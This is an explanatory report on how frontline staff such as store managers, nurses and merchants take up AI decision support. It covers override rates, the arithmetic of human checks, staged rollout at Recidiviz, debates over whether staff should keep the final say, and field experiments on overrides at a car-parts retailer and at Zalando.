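# How Frontline Staff Take Up AI Decision Support: Staged Rollout and Human Checks

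## What AI decision support is and what an organisation must decide

AI decision support is software that recommends an action or raises an alert and leaves the decision to a person. Retailers use it to order stock and set prices, and hospitals use it to check prescriptions. The people who receive the advice are mostly frontline staff, such as store managers, nurses and farm advisers. Frontline staff carry out an organisation's operational work and act directly on its decisions. Some of the software runs on recent AI models, but much of it still uses older forecasting methods or fixed rules.

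Supermarket ordering is a typical case. *Discretion in Automated Supermarket Replenishment* describes a European chain where one person in each store handles the orders for a product group, such as packaged meat or ready-made meals. The system forecasts sales, accounts for stock on hand and proposes a quantity for every item. The person sees the quantity but not how it was calculated, and either confirms or changes it. Across about 11,300 proposals, staff left 78.7% unchanged, cut 15.7% and raised 5.6%. The chain allows changes because staff talk to customers and may notice signs of demand that are missing from the forecast. Relevant facts that staff know but the system lacks are called private information, and they are the usual argument for keeping a person in the decision.

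Some decision support systems warn doctors when a drug they are prescribing interacts with another the patient already takes. Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023), in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, counted 7,098 such warnings during 2020 in one hospital in Medina, Saudi Arabia. Doctors overrode 92.2% of them. An override is a decision by staff to reject or change a recommendation, and many of these overrides did not reject the advice entirely. The most common reason doctors gave was that they would monitor the patient as recommended (33%), and another 27.1% said they would adjust the dose as recommended.

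Adherence, the share of recommendations that staff follow, was therefore about 79% in the supermarket and 8% in the hospital. Adherence alone does not show how well staff decided, because it counts wrong recommendations as well as right ones. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, a study of primary care practices between 2009 and 2011, reviewers examined 496 overridden interaction warnings from the 62 clinicians who overrode most often and judged 68.2% of the overrides appropriate.

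### From advice to automatic action

Systems differ in how much they require of staff. The least demanding give advice that staff can ignore, such as a passive alert in a medical record system, which appears on the screen while the prescriber carries on working. A soft stop requires the prescriber to acknowledge the advice, but only a click is needed to dismiss it. A hard stop blocks the order. *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety* gives the example of a hard stop that lifts only after the prescriber consults a pharmacist or a specialist.

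Pre-filled defaults look like plain advice but influence decisions more. *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina* describes prescription forms that opened with three, five or seven days of opioids already entered. The prescriber can change the number, but it stays if they do nothing. The supermarket's proposed order works much the same way.

At the far end, the system acts and people supervise, but their right to override it can still vary. Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026), in *A Simple Solution to Improving Human Supervision of Algorithms*, studied a Chinese retailer that uses an algorithm to restock more than 59,000 vending machines. In their experiment, some workers could not override the algorithm, some could do so freely, and some could make at most two downward changes per machine.

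The timing of a review matters as much as the right itself. In Utah, an AI system from the company Doctronic has been processing renewals of common prescriptions since early 2026. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, doctors were still reviewing renewals seven months into the pilot, and the company planned to sample 10% of cases in the next phase. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* gives a slightly different account, in which physicians review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 retrospectively. Either way, the nature of the review changes. A doctor who looks before the renewal goes through can stop it, while one who looks afterwards can find the mistake and perhaps repair it, but the patient may already have the pills. Only the earlier review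 is a human check, a point at which a person must review a recommendation before it takes effect. When the state's medical licensing board called for the pilot's suspension in April, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) cited this check, stating that a licensed physician was reviewing every refill.

### Three choices

An organisation adopting AI decision support has to decide where to start. It can begin with easy tasks or hard ones, and at one site or all of them. It can also begin in shadow mode, where the system runs on live cases and its output is recorded but not shown to staff. A staged rollout then adds users, introduces harder tasks or gives the system more authority in steps, with each step depending on the results of the previous one.

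The organisation also has to decide how to explain the advice. Explanations matter most for counterintuitive recommendations, which conflict with an experienced worker's first judgement. When the advice matches what the worker would have done anyway, following it changes nothing. Any gain from the system can only come from cases where the two differ, and those are also the cases where a system error can do damage. An explanation that merely makes staff more likely to accept advice therefore increases both the gains from correct advice and the damage from errors.

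Finally, the organisation must choose which decisions still need a human check, who carries it out, and whether reviewers see every case or a sample. Review takes staff time and can also make decisions worse, as the arithmetic below shows.

### What makes a task high-stakes

Zhang (2025), in *Using Imperfect AI to Support High-Stakes Decisions*, uses "high-stakes" for applications where bad decisions can have highly negative consequences. An organisation needs to know how severe the consequences of a task could be, but also whether anyone can undo the decision, who bears the loss, and how soon a mistake shows.

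The errors in the two opening cases differ greatly in severity. Too small an order leaves a gap on a shelf, while the inappropriate overrides described in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* exposed patients to risks including heart damage and sharp falls in blood pressure.

Reversibility can depend on company rules as much as on the physical world. The supermarket can order more at the next opportunity. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) explains that the fashion retailer Zara cannot raise a price during a clearance sale, so it cannot correct a markdown that is too deep. The paper also describes two failures of unsupervised pricing software. One put a price of $23 million on a textbook, which any shopper can see is a mistake. The other priced thousands of products at £0.01 and cost many small vendors up to £100,000. Error cost, the loss that follows when a wrong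 decision takes effect, has to include harm to people outside the organisation, such as these vendors. That harm is easy to miss because it may never appear in the organisation's own accounts.

How long bad advice takes to show also matters, because in the meantime losses can build up and staff lack the feedback they need to learn when the system is wrong. In the supermarket chain, deliveries arrive two to four days after the order and have to last one to seven days, so an order that is too small leaves an empty shelf within eleven days. Bad advice on what to sow may not show until harvest. Even the supermarket's feedback is incomplete, since the tills record only what customers bought, not what they would have bought from a full shelf.

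### Rejecting too much and accepting too much

Low use of decision support is older than modern AI. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca cite a 2010 example from the retail researchers Fisher and Raman, in which a consumer electronics company gave its experts an inventory tool and, a year later, they were rejecting or changing over 80% of its recommendations. Fisher and Raman blamed the retailer for working on the technical side of forecasting and neglecting how managers behave. Some store managers still override AI orders because they fear empty shelves, according to The Packer's *AI Cuts Food Waste in the Produce Aisle*, a trade press report from June 2026.

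One possible explanation is algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use a system's advice even when it performs better than the person. An 80% override rate does not prove aversion, because the tool may have been poor or the experts may have had information it lacked. Another possible explanation is alert fatigue, a decline in attention to alerts because too many are false or unimportant. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* notes that fatigue from one type of alert can spread to others.

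The opposite failure is automation bias, a tendency to accept a system's output without checking it enough. Researchers often call accepting wrong advice over-reliance and rejecting right advice under-reliance, and the same person can do both on the same day.

### The four outcomes

If each recommendation is either right or wrong, and staff either follow it or reject it, there are four possible outcomes. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that staff make a good decision in two of them, when they follow right advice and when they reject wrong advice. The share of good decisions is the sum of the shares of these two outcomes.

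Three numbers are enough to calculate it. Let p be the system's accuracy, the share of its recommendations that are right. Let a be the share of right recommendations that staff accept. Let c be the catch rate, the share of wrong recommendations that a human check stops. Then:

share of good decisions = p·a + (1 − p)·c

Human checks can make decisions worse if staff reject too many correct recommendations. If a system is right 90% of the time (p = 0.90), and staff accept 80% of its correct recommendations (a = 0.80) and catch half of its errors (c = 0.50), the share of good decisions is 0.72 + 0.05 = 0.77. It would be 0.90 if they followed every recommendation. If they accept 98% of correct recommendations and still catch half of the errors, the share is 0.882 + 0.05 = 0.932, which is better than following every recommendation.

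| Outcome | Share of all decisions | Per 1,000 when a = 0.80 | Per 1,000 when a = 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | p·a | 720 | 882 |
| Right advice rejected | p·(1 − a) | 180 | 18 |
| Wrong advice followed | (1 − p)·(1 − c) | 50 | 50 |
| Wrong advice caught | (1 − p)·c | 50 | 50 |
| Good decisions in total | p·a + (1 − p)·c | 770 | 932 |

The check beats automatic acceptance only if it stops more wrong recommendations than right ones, that is, if (1 − p)·c is greater than p·(1 − a). A good system produces so many right recommendations that even a low rate of false rejection (stopping a right recommendation) adds up. If the system is 90% accurate and staff catch half of its wrong recommendations, the check is better only if they reject fewer than one in 18 of the right ones. At 99% accuracy and the same catch rate, the limit is about one in 200.

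Some skill at spotting errors is therefore not enough. The staff in the first example reject wrong advice two and a half times as often as right advice (50% against 20%), so they clearly have some ability to tell the two apart. Yet they still make 13 fewer good decisions in every hundred than if they had followed all the advice. Schoeffer and colleagues show by the same reasoning that if staff follow less than 2p − 1 of the advice, where p is the system's accuracy, the result is always worse than following all of it, however well they choose what to reject. For a system that is 90% accurate, that threshold is 80%.

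*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, November 2026) reports an experiment that provides values for the formula. In it, 240 people judged whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable, with advice from an AI model. The researchers chose the listings so that the advice was right 75% of the time. Participants rejected right advice in 20.8% of all trials and caught wrong advice in 9.7%, so a was about 0.72 and c about 0.39. Their decisions were right about 64% of the time, 11 points below what they would have achieved by always accepting the advice. The researchers tried four ways of presenting the advice, and none raised accuracy above 66.9%. Participants had some experience of used cars, but the researchers deliberately excluded dealers and appraisers. Staff with years in a job and private information about the case could well do better.

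Blind acceptance is still unsafe, because staff who accept everything are only as accurate as the system, and its accuracy can change. If it fell from 90% to 60%, their good decisions would also fall to 60%, while the more careful staff from the second example would still reach about 79%. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) makes the related point that people who comply with an accurate system may perform well without being able to tell good advice from bad.

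### What the formula assumes

The formula assumes that rejecting right advice produces a wrong decision and that rejecting wrong advice produces a right one. This holds when there are only two options, as with the used cars, but is less reliable for order quantities. A manager who changes a good proposal of 40 units to 38 has probably done no harm, and one who changes a proposal of 40 to 60 when the store needed 20 has made the order worse. The supermarket's 78.7% adherence should therefore not be compared with the 80% threshold.

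Medical treatment decisions can also fall between accepting and rejecting advice. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), participants chose from a grid of fluid volumes and doses of vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure. Some chose a treatment one step away from the AI's suggestion. This partial agreement helped preserve the quality of decisions when the advice was poor, but a simple count of accepted and rejected advice does not capture it.

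The formula also gives every wrong decision the same weight, so a check that fails the formula can still be worth keeping if the errors it catches would do far more harm than blocking good advice.

Finally, an organisation can only use the formula if it knows which recommendations were right, and the Utah pilot shows that this can be hard to establish. Fierce Healthcare reports that reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals the AI recommended. When the first physician asked for more information instead, a second physician reviewed the request and in most cases disagreed with it. Whether the first physician had caught an error or made a false rejection depends on whose judgement counts as the standard. The outcome of a case does not always settle the question either. In Zhang's example, two loan applicants with the same profile get the same recommendation from the AI, but one may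 default while the other does not.

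## Four views on how much to leave to frontline staff

Who should have the last word when staff and the system disagree depends partly on who is right more often and partly on who answers for the result. People who agree on the facts can still disagree about the second. Nurses' unions and medical associations want staff to keep the final say. Researchers in the tradition of the psychologist Paul Meehl favour limiting staff overrides where the system has the better record. Some organisations that build AI tools would extend a system's authority in steps. Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, thinks a human check often reassures people without protecting them.

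### Staff should keep the final say

National Nurses United, a US union of nearly 225,000 registered nurses, published a *Nurses and Patients' Bill of Rights* on AI in April 2024. It asserts that clinicians have a right to override AI decisions when clinically appropriate, "without the threat of discipline or discharge". This protection matters because a nurse who risks a warning for every override has little real authority, even if the software allows overrides.

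Much of the union's case rests on information that staff have and the system lacks. Its executive director, Bonnie Castillo, told the US Senate in a statement that patients are unique and that health care is made up of non-routine situations. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023), a legal study of the people whom regulators place in automated decisions, gives an example of what a system can miss. Software that calculates the risk of a treatment may assume that the patient can have a blood transfusion. That calculation does not hold for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses transfusions, but a doctor who knows the patient can correct for it.

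Many nurses say they disagree with the software and cannot always override it. Fierce Healthcare's *National Nurses United pushes back against deployment of 'unproven' AI in healthcare* describes a union survey in which half the respondents worked for employers that use an algorithm to score patient acuity (roughly, how much care a patient needs). Of those nurses, 69% said their own assessments differed from the computer's. The scores influence how many nurses a hospital calls in for a shift. Where hospitals used an algorithm to predict patient outcomes, 40% of nurses said they could not override a prediction they disagreed with. The union surveyed its own members on an issue it campaigns about, and we cannot tell from the 69% figure whether the nurses' assessments or the software's were correct.

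Staff are also accountable for the result. The American Nurses Association's *The Ethical Use of Artificial Intelligence in Nursing Practice* cites the profession's code of ethics, under which nurses are accountable for their decisions and technology is an adjunct to their knowledge and skill. It would be unfair to hold a nurse responsible for a decision she had no power to refuse, so a hospital that took away the final say would also have to accept the blame. Nursing leaders convened by the American Nurses Association (2026) listed unclear accountability and the erosion of professional judgement through overreliance on AI among the main risks of AI in their work. The second risk is a problem for this position, because a right to overrule the software is less useful to staff who have got out of the habit of judging for themselves.

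Doctors' organisations hold a similar view. Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) reports that the American Medical Association released a framework in August insisting that doctors remain central to patient care. EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* reports a survey in which 99% of physicians said they should retain final authority over AI-assisted recommendations, and none thought AI should manage routine clinical decisions without a physician's oversight. But the physicians were answering a question about their own authority, so their near-unanimity is weak evidence that they are right.

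Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *The Nurses Union Breaking Ranks to Fight AI in Hospitals*, reports that the nurses' union accepts that AI could help its members, though it has criticised how hospitals use it more loudly than most American unions have. The union wants to bargain over a tool before a hospital selects it, and it wants developers and employers to be responsible for showing that the tool is safe. According to National Nurses United, nurses at two University of Southern California hospitals planned a picket over an AI scheduling platform, and days before it was due, the employer committed to centring nurses' judgement in decisions about care and staffing.

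An employer who isn't persuaded by these arguments may still have a practical reason to leave staff the final say, because people may use a tool more readily if they are free to refuse it. Field studies can test whether this is true.

The union's wording covers overrides that are "clinically appropriate" but leaves open who judges which ones are. If only the nurse who made the override can judge it, the condition doesn't limit overrides at all. If the hospital judges it by what the software recommended, the nurse no longer has the final say.

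### Overrides should be limited where the system does better

Meehl's *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) compared two ways of making predictions from facts about a person. A clinician can weigh the facts in his head, or a formula can combine them by a fixed rule. Meehl found about 20 studies that compared the two, and in every one the formula did at least as well as the clinicians. Later comparisons mostly had the same result. Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* quotes the book's 1996 preface, in which Meehl reports that clinicians predicted better in no more than 5% of 136 studies.

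The formula can use what staff notice. In one early comparison involving psychiatric staff, the formula weighed impressions of the kind the staff formed in their daily work. In a supermarket, the equivalent would be a manager who tells the system about a street festival on Saturday and leaves it to work out how much more chicken to order.

A formula can do better than a person with the same facts partly because human judgement is noisy, meaning that it varies for reasons unrelated to the case. A tired manager may order differently from a rested one, while a formula gives the same answer to the same inputs. Crootof and colleagues, who take no side between people and algorithms, agree that algorithms can consider more factors and are better at treating like cases alike. Human judgement can also be biased, meaning that it leans in one direction. The store managers who override AI orders because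 they fear empty shelves tend to order too much.

*Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005) recounts how Meehl defended the comparison against many objections. The most important one for frontline staff is that the clinician may know something the formula leaves out. In Meehl's example, a formula predicts with high confidence that a man will go to the cinema, but an observer knows that he has just broken his leg. The observer should obviously overrule the formula. But people given this freedom may start to overrule the formula too often, on facts that are much less decisive.

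These studies compare clinicians with formulas. They do not show what happens when someone sees the formula's answer and can change it, as most frontline staff can. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied this situation in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, using decisions by bail judges who saw an algorithm's recommendation and could override it. When they did, 90% of the judges performed worse than the algorithm, and most made overrides that were no better than random. The remaining 10% outperformed it on both accuracy and fairness. The evidence on why is only suggestive, but these judges seemed to use more relevant private information and to overreact less to highly salient events. Limiting overrides would have improved most judges' decisions, but banning them completely would have prevented the best judges from using what they knew.

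In August 2026, the physician and bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel, the investor Vinod Khosla and their co-authors published a commentary in the medical journal *JAMA*, also hosted by Khosla's investment firm, Khosla Ventures. They argue that AI alone is likely to give better care in the cognitive parts of medicine than doctors alone or doctors working with AI. They disagree with the physician Robert Wachter, who expects the highest tier of care to come from AI-aided doctors and describes AI-only care as medicine's "economy class".

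Medical Economics summarises the evidence Emanuel and co-authors cite. A 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine, found that pairing people with AI improved results where the people alone had been better than the AI. Where the AI alone had been better, adding a person made results significantly worse. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies found that teams of physicians and AI did not outperform the AI alone. Emanuel and co-authors blame algorithm aversion and deskilling (the loss of abilities people no longer practise). The false rejections in the arithmetic of the four outcomes would produce the same pattern.

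The forecast concerns five cognitive tasks, and its authors call it "unsettling". epocrates reports that they expect autonomous AI in some clinical workflows by 2030, and notes that regulation and liability still assume a supervising human. The May 2026 article *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* in *BMJ Digital Health & AI* accepts that, on complex medical reasoning, AI alone can outperform people who have access to the same AI, but adds that the studies showing this do not reflect the breadth or depth of clinical practice. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, the physician Sumant Ranji finds another reason for caution in medicine's decades of experience with quality improvement.

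An employer can act on this view without removing people altogether. It can cap overrides, as the Chinese vending-machine retailer tried. The results from the bail judges suggest another option, giving wider discretion to staff with a record of good overrides. The employer would need to keep those records and have enough cases per person to tell skill from luck.

### Authority should grow in stages

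Limiting overrides where the system has the better record works only if someone knows that record. Nobody knows it for a new tool, at least not in the place where staff will use it. Some organisations therefore start with close review and relax it as results come in. Utah's prescription pilot followed this approach on paper.

Recidiviz, an American nonprofit that builds software for prisons and for probation and parole agencies, has published its procedure for deploying AI in unusual detail. *How We Deploy AI, and Why We Do It Carefully* (Inagaki, 2026) describes a tool that transcribes meetings between officers and the people they supervise and picks out the important information. The tool drafts a record and does not recommend a decision, but an error can still affect someone's liberty. If a note records that a client admitted to drug use when the client denied it, an officer may act on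 it.

Recidiviz extends the tool in four phases:

| Phase | Staff using the tool | Review by Recidiviz | Weekly limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–2, with Recidiviz present | People read every output within two business days | 20 meetings |
| 2 | Up to 5 | People read every output, and an AI system also evaluates the outputs | 50 meetings |
| 3 | Up to 10 | People read 10%, including everything flagged | 200 meetings |
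| 4 | Up to 20 | People read a statistically meaningful sample, and the AI system evaluates every output | None |

Reviewers grade each output by the harm it could do. They mark it "bad" if it could lead to the wrong administrative response, and "partial" if it contains a significant mistake that would only cause hassle, such as assigning a task to the wrong person. The rates of both must fall below set thresholds before the next phase begins, and the thresholds get stricter with each phase. If errors rise for a sustained period, the tool goes back a phase. Inagaki considers a single accuracy figure such as "98% error free" uninformative, because the other 2% could be misplaced timestamps or false admissions of drug use.

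The argument for this design is sound. Early on, the organisation knows little about the tool, so it caps the number of people a mistake can reach and reviews every record. Those reviews also provide the examples the automated evaluator uses to recognise a good record, which makes it possible to review less later. People keep reading samples after full release because the underlying AI models can change.

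The weak point of staged rollout is that it can miss rare errors. Suppose a tool makes a dangerous mistake once in every 1,000 meetings. At 20 meetings a week, ten weeks of the first phase would cover 200 meetings, with an 82% chance that the mistake would never occur. Ten weeks of the third phase would cover 2,000 meetings and probably include it, but by then people read only a tenth of the outputs and depend on the automated evaluator to flag problems in the rest. A tool can therefore pass the early gates and still have a serious fault. Staging is worth doing anyway because it limits the damage from such a fault while the volume is low.

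Inagaki also holds that overall improvement does not justify a worse outcome for any individual. Emanuel and co-authors compare the overall quality of care, so for them a system that harms a few patients whom a doctor would have helped could still be the better choice. More data would not settle this disagreement. Taken literally, Inagaki's standard would rule out any tool that ever makes a serious mistake. In practice, Recidiviz sets a maximum rate for such mistakes, as any organisation that uses the tool must.

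### A human check can give false assurance

Ben Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, doubts that people can oversee these algorithms as policymakers expect. Green collected 41 laws, bills, guidelines and other documents from around the world that call for such oversight. Twenty restrict fully automated decisions, fourteen stress that staff can use their discretion, and seven ask for human input that is "meaningful".

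An agency can satisfy a ban on purely automated decisions by having someone approve every output without looking at it. Green argues that giving people real discretion does not solve the problem either, because they tend to use it badly. London police officers who checked the matches of a live facial recognition system judged them correct three times as often as they were. American judges have often made the opposite error, overriding recommendations to release defendants and so detaining more people. The documents mostly take "meaningful" oversight to mean that reviewers have the authority to disagree, understand the system and consider all the relevant information. Green finds that authority alone does not improve outcomes and that automation bias persists despite both training and explicit instructions to verify.

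One reason to expect this is that agencies usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff do, then ask the same staff to pick out its mistakes. Green considers that task harder than making the prediction.

Green and Emanuel's group agree almost entirely up to this point, but they draw different conclusions. Emanuel and co-authors conclude that people should step back from tasks the AI does better, whereas Green worries that the promise of a human check leads agencies to adopt flawed systems they would otherwise have rejected. Green argues that if officials trust an algorithm only on condition that staff frequently overrule it, they should improve it or stop using it.

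In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a program that scores how likely a defendant is to be arrested again, in sentencing. The court knew of concerns about errors and bias in such scores and relied on judges' discretion to deal with them. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this reasoning is contradictory, because the score can improve sentences only by changing some of them, and there is no reason to use it if it may not change any.

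#### Where the blame lands

Green's objection also concerns responsibility. Detroit police arrested a man after their facial recognition system wrongly matched him to a suspect. The vendors blamed the system's users, and the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work. A detective and a commanding officer faced discipline. Yet the chief had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and the department's leaders, not the detective, had decided to buy and use it.

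Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) gave this pattern its name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had only limited control over it. Here the human protects the technology's reputation instead of being protected.

Elish's main historical case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They believed there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Less than two weeks later, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident on human error in a headline. Elish accepts that the operators made matters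 worse. But other people had designed the control room, and the managers had chosen to keep the reactor running through weeks of trouble with the pipe whose blockage started the accident.

Frontline staff can end up in this position without any dramatic failure. Crootof and colleagues describe American doctors who must consult an algorithm's risk score before they prescribe controlled drugs such as opioids. The vendor insists that the score does not replace the doctor's diagnosis. But a doctor who prescribes to a patient with a high score risks prosecution, so in practice doctors have little freedom to overrule the algorithm. The nurses' union asks for protection from discipline because of the same danger. Elish's argument counts against employers who grant a right to override and then treat it as proof that whatever went wrong was the worker's choice, but not against the right itself.

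#### Green's alternative

Green proposes moving most of the scrutiny from individual decisions to the earlier decision to adopt the system, where the people with power over the outcome have to justify their choices. Green does not want algorithms to run without people.

An agency would first have to justify the algorithm in writing. Some uses, among which Green includes facial recognition by the police, would be forbidden however accurate the system became. For the rest, the agency would consider how much individual discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is relative to the stakes. People should decide alone where the decision needs much discretion and the algorithm is not trustworthy. The agency can rely mainly on the algorithm where the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, and too much human involvement in these cases could lower the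 quality of decisions. In the mixed cases, people decide alone by default, and the agency may add the algorithm only if tests show it improves their decisions.

Those tests would cover people and the algorithm together. Developers would start with laypeople in a laboratory, where trials are quick and harm no one, then repeat the experiment with practitioners and keep monitoring after launch. The justification would need approval from the public or an elected body. Green's model is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's consent before they use surveillance technology.

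A supermarket chain does not answer to a city council, so it cannot copy the last step directly. Bargaining with staff before choosing a tool, as the nurses demand of hospitals, would serve part of the same purpose, because it also forces the buyer to defend the purchase to people it will affect.

#### What Green's critics can answer

The main reply is that people do more in a decision than catch errors. Crootof and colleagues list nine roles that a regulator might want a person to fill, including explaining the decision to those it affects, treating them with dignity, taking over when the system breaks down, and slowing the process down. A caseworker who catches few of an algorithm's mistakes may still be the only one who can tell a family why it lost a benefit. The agency should stop presenting that caseworker as a safeguard against mistakes, but a low catch rate alone doesn't prove that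 the caseworker is useless.

Crootof and colleagues otherwise share much of Green's complaint. They find that regulators rarely state which role they want the person to play, and without that nobody can tell whether the person is succeeding. They also recognize that the required proof could be difficult to produce. It is hard to test whether a human check prevents train crashes, and harder to test whether it protects dignity or fairness, because people disagree about what success would look like. An agency held strictly to Green's standard might never be able to justify a check meant to protect dignity.

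Some checks also fail for reasons that an employer could remove. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats oversight as a problem of organisational design first and interface design second. Its conditions include training that covers cases where the system is known to be wrong, and an assurance that reviewers with a target for the number of cases handled will not harm their careers by overriding the system. Green accepts that better design could help and mentions one promising method, in which people commit to a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's suggestion. But Green adds that even a perfect check would not justify a system that violates people's rights, and might make such a system harder to oppose.

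Even a bad check can be better than none. A Michigan state agency used a program called MIDAS to accuse people of unemployment benefit fraud and begin taking money from their wages and tax refunds, without human involvement. Crootof and colleagues report that an audit found 93% of these determinations to be wrong, compared with 44% when a human reviewer took part. The cases that reached a reviewer may have differed from the others, so the gap does not measure how much the reviewers helped, and an error rate of 44% is still hardly a success for human review. Each side can use the case, though it fits Green's advice best, since no amount of checking would have made MIDAS worth using.

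### Where the views disagree about facts

Some of this dispute is about values, such as whether an average gain can justify a loss to one person. Much of it depends on five questions that studies of real workplaces can help answer.

The nurses' union expects overrides to help, because staff know things the system does not, while Meehl's followers expect them to do harm. Among the bail judges, some judges' overrides helped and others' did harm. Results can also vary with the task. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (2020) found that overrides at a car-parts retailer cut profitability by 5.77% overall but raised it for products in their growth stage. Asking whose overrides help, and on which cases, may be more useful than asking whether overrides help in general.

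Uptake is hard to interpret, whether it is low or high. When 69% of nurses say their assessments differ from the computer's, the union sees a faulty tool, but Emanuel's group could see algorithm aversion. Green cites European and British guidance under which a decision may count as purely automated if reviewers agree with the algorithm too often, but careful reviewers would also agree often with an excellent system.

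The nurses' union demands access to the reasons for AI recommendations, and several of the policies in Green's survey depend on reviewers understanding the system. But Green cites experiments from 2019 to 2021 in which explanations did not help people use predictions better and sometimes made them trust wrong ones more. If the same is true of newer systems in real jobs, a hospital could not count on explanations to help nurses spot errors, though nurses may still have a right to an explanation.

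A staged rollout that begins with simple work assumes that success on easy tasks predicts success on hard ones, at least to some degree. The Recidiviz phases offer little evidence for or against this, since they add users and meetings but keep the task the same. Green would expect trouble wherever the harder task requires staff to weigh a prediction against other considerations, because an algorithm can predict well without helping staff do that weighing.

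**Do reviewers catch errors?** Green's evidence is mixed. Staff at a child welfare agency in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of the errors made by an algorithm that scored families for risk. Whether reviewers catch errors probably depends a good deal on who they are and the conditions they work in. Recidiviz employs trained evaluators, who have two days to compare each output with written criteria. A nurse during a shift has other patients waiting and may have only the algorithm's score to judge by.

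## Whether staff overrides improve on the recommendation

When a manager rejects a recommendation, the company sees how the manager's choice turned out but not how the recommendation would have done, so it cannot easily tell whether overrides help. The best evidence comes from companies that ignored some overrides at random and compared the results.

### New car parts and old ones

Saravanan Kesavan and Tarun Kushwaha ran the experiment in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* at an American car-parts retailer. Its merchants, the head-office buyers who decide what each store stocks, had a tool that forecast demand for every part in every store and flagged weak sellers for removal. They overrode it 71.24% of the time, according to *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022). In the experiment, the retailer carried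 out the merchants' overrides in some stores and ignored them in others, chosen at random. The trial lasted 12 months and covered more than 30,000 products, according to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021).

The overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% on average. They raised it by more than 23% for growth-stage products, which are new to the market, but lowered it for mature and declining products, which make up most of the range.

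Private information held by merchants would produce this pattern. The tool relied partly on each product's sales history, which a new part lacks, but merchants could learn about demand from manufacturers. While a car is under warranty, its owner takes it to a dealership for repairs, and the dealership buys parts directly from the manufacturers. Those manufacturers also supply the retailer, so a merchant who talks to them can find out how a part is selling before the retailer has sold many itself. The researchers learned in interviews that such conversations happen all the time. Once a part has years of sales behind it, the tool has plenty of data and the merchant's contacts add little.

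It can also take merchants a long time to find out that keeping a part was a mistake, because the industry sells through its stock only about once a year.

FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance*, written by four accounting researchers, gives a fuller count of mistakes at a car-parts retailer. In one product category, managers overrode the model's stocking advice in 48% of decisions. They got 53% of all decisions right. Overrides that were probably mistaken made up 38% of all decisions, and in another 10% managers accepted advice they could have improved.

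These figures roughly fit the formula for the four outcomes. They imply that the model was right about 80% of the time and that managers accepted only a little over half of its good recommendations. Managers corrected about half of its poor ones, but they lost far more by rejecting good recommendations than they gained from those corrections.

The managers had some sense of when to step in. The odds of an override were 10% higher for a brand-new part than for a five-year-old one, and nearly 6% higher when demand was volatile. Overrides improved stocking decisions in these cases, but overrides made under pressure from store owners made decisions worse. Independent owners watched their cash closely and tended to see the model as a sales ploy. For their stores, 37% of overrides were towards stocking less, compared with 7% for company-owned stores, and the independent stores often missed out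 on parts that would have sold. The managers were giving these owners what they wanted, so better information would not have fixed the problem.

### Discounts at Zalando

*Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments at Zalando, a large European online fashion retailer where three of the four authors worked. Each week, an algorithm sets a discount of between 0% and 70% for each product in each country. Category managers, whose category may be as narrow as men's outdoor sportswear, can override it to set a lower price. They know the latest trends, which are hard to turn into data. But they apply the same discount in every country, while the algorithm can vary it. Their overrides affected about 7% of daily prices and 15% of revenue.

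Zalando ranked overrides by the predicted difference in profit margin between the algorithm's price and the manager's, and ran the first experiment only on the less promising half, which covered about 33,000 products in 12 countries. For 15 days the company blocked the overrides for a random part of this group, without telling the managers. Blocking them raised prices by 30%, cut sales by 65% and increased profit by 237%. The percentage increase in profit is so large partly because profit with the overrides was small. With the overrides in place, either the better-ranked or the worse-ranked products in this group would have lost money on average.

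The second experiment covered 650,000 products in eight countries for 13 days, and this time Zalando blocked every override in the treatment group. Among the products that managers had tried to reprice, revenue fell by 38%. Profit fell by about 13%, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change. Huelden and colleagues also split the overrides by predicted quality. Blocking the better half cut profit by 32%, while blocking the worse half raised it by about 10%, though that increase could also be chance.

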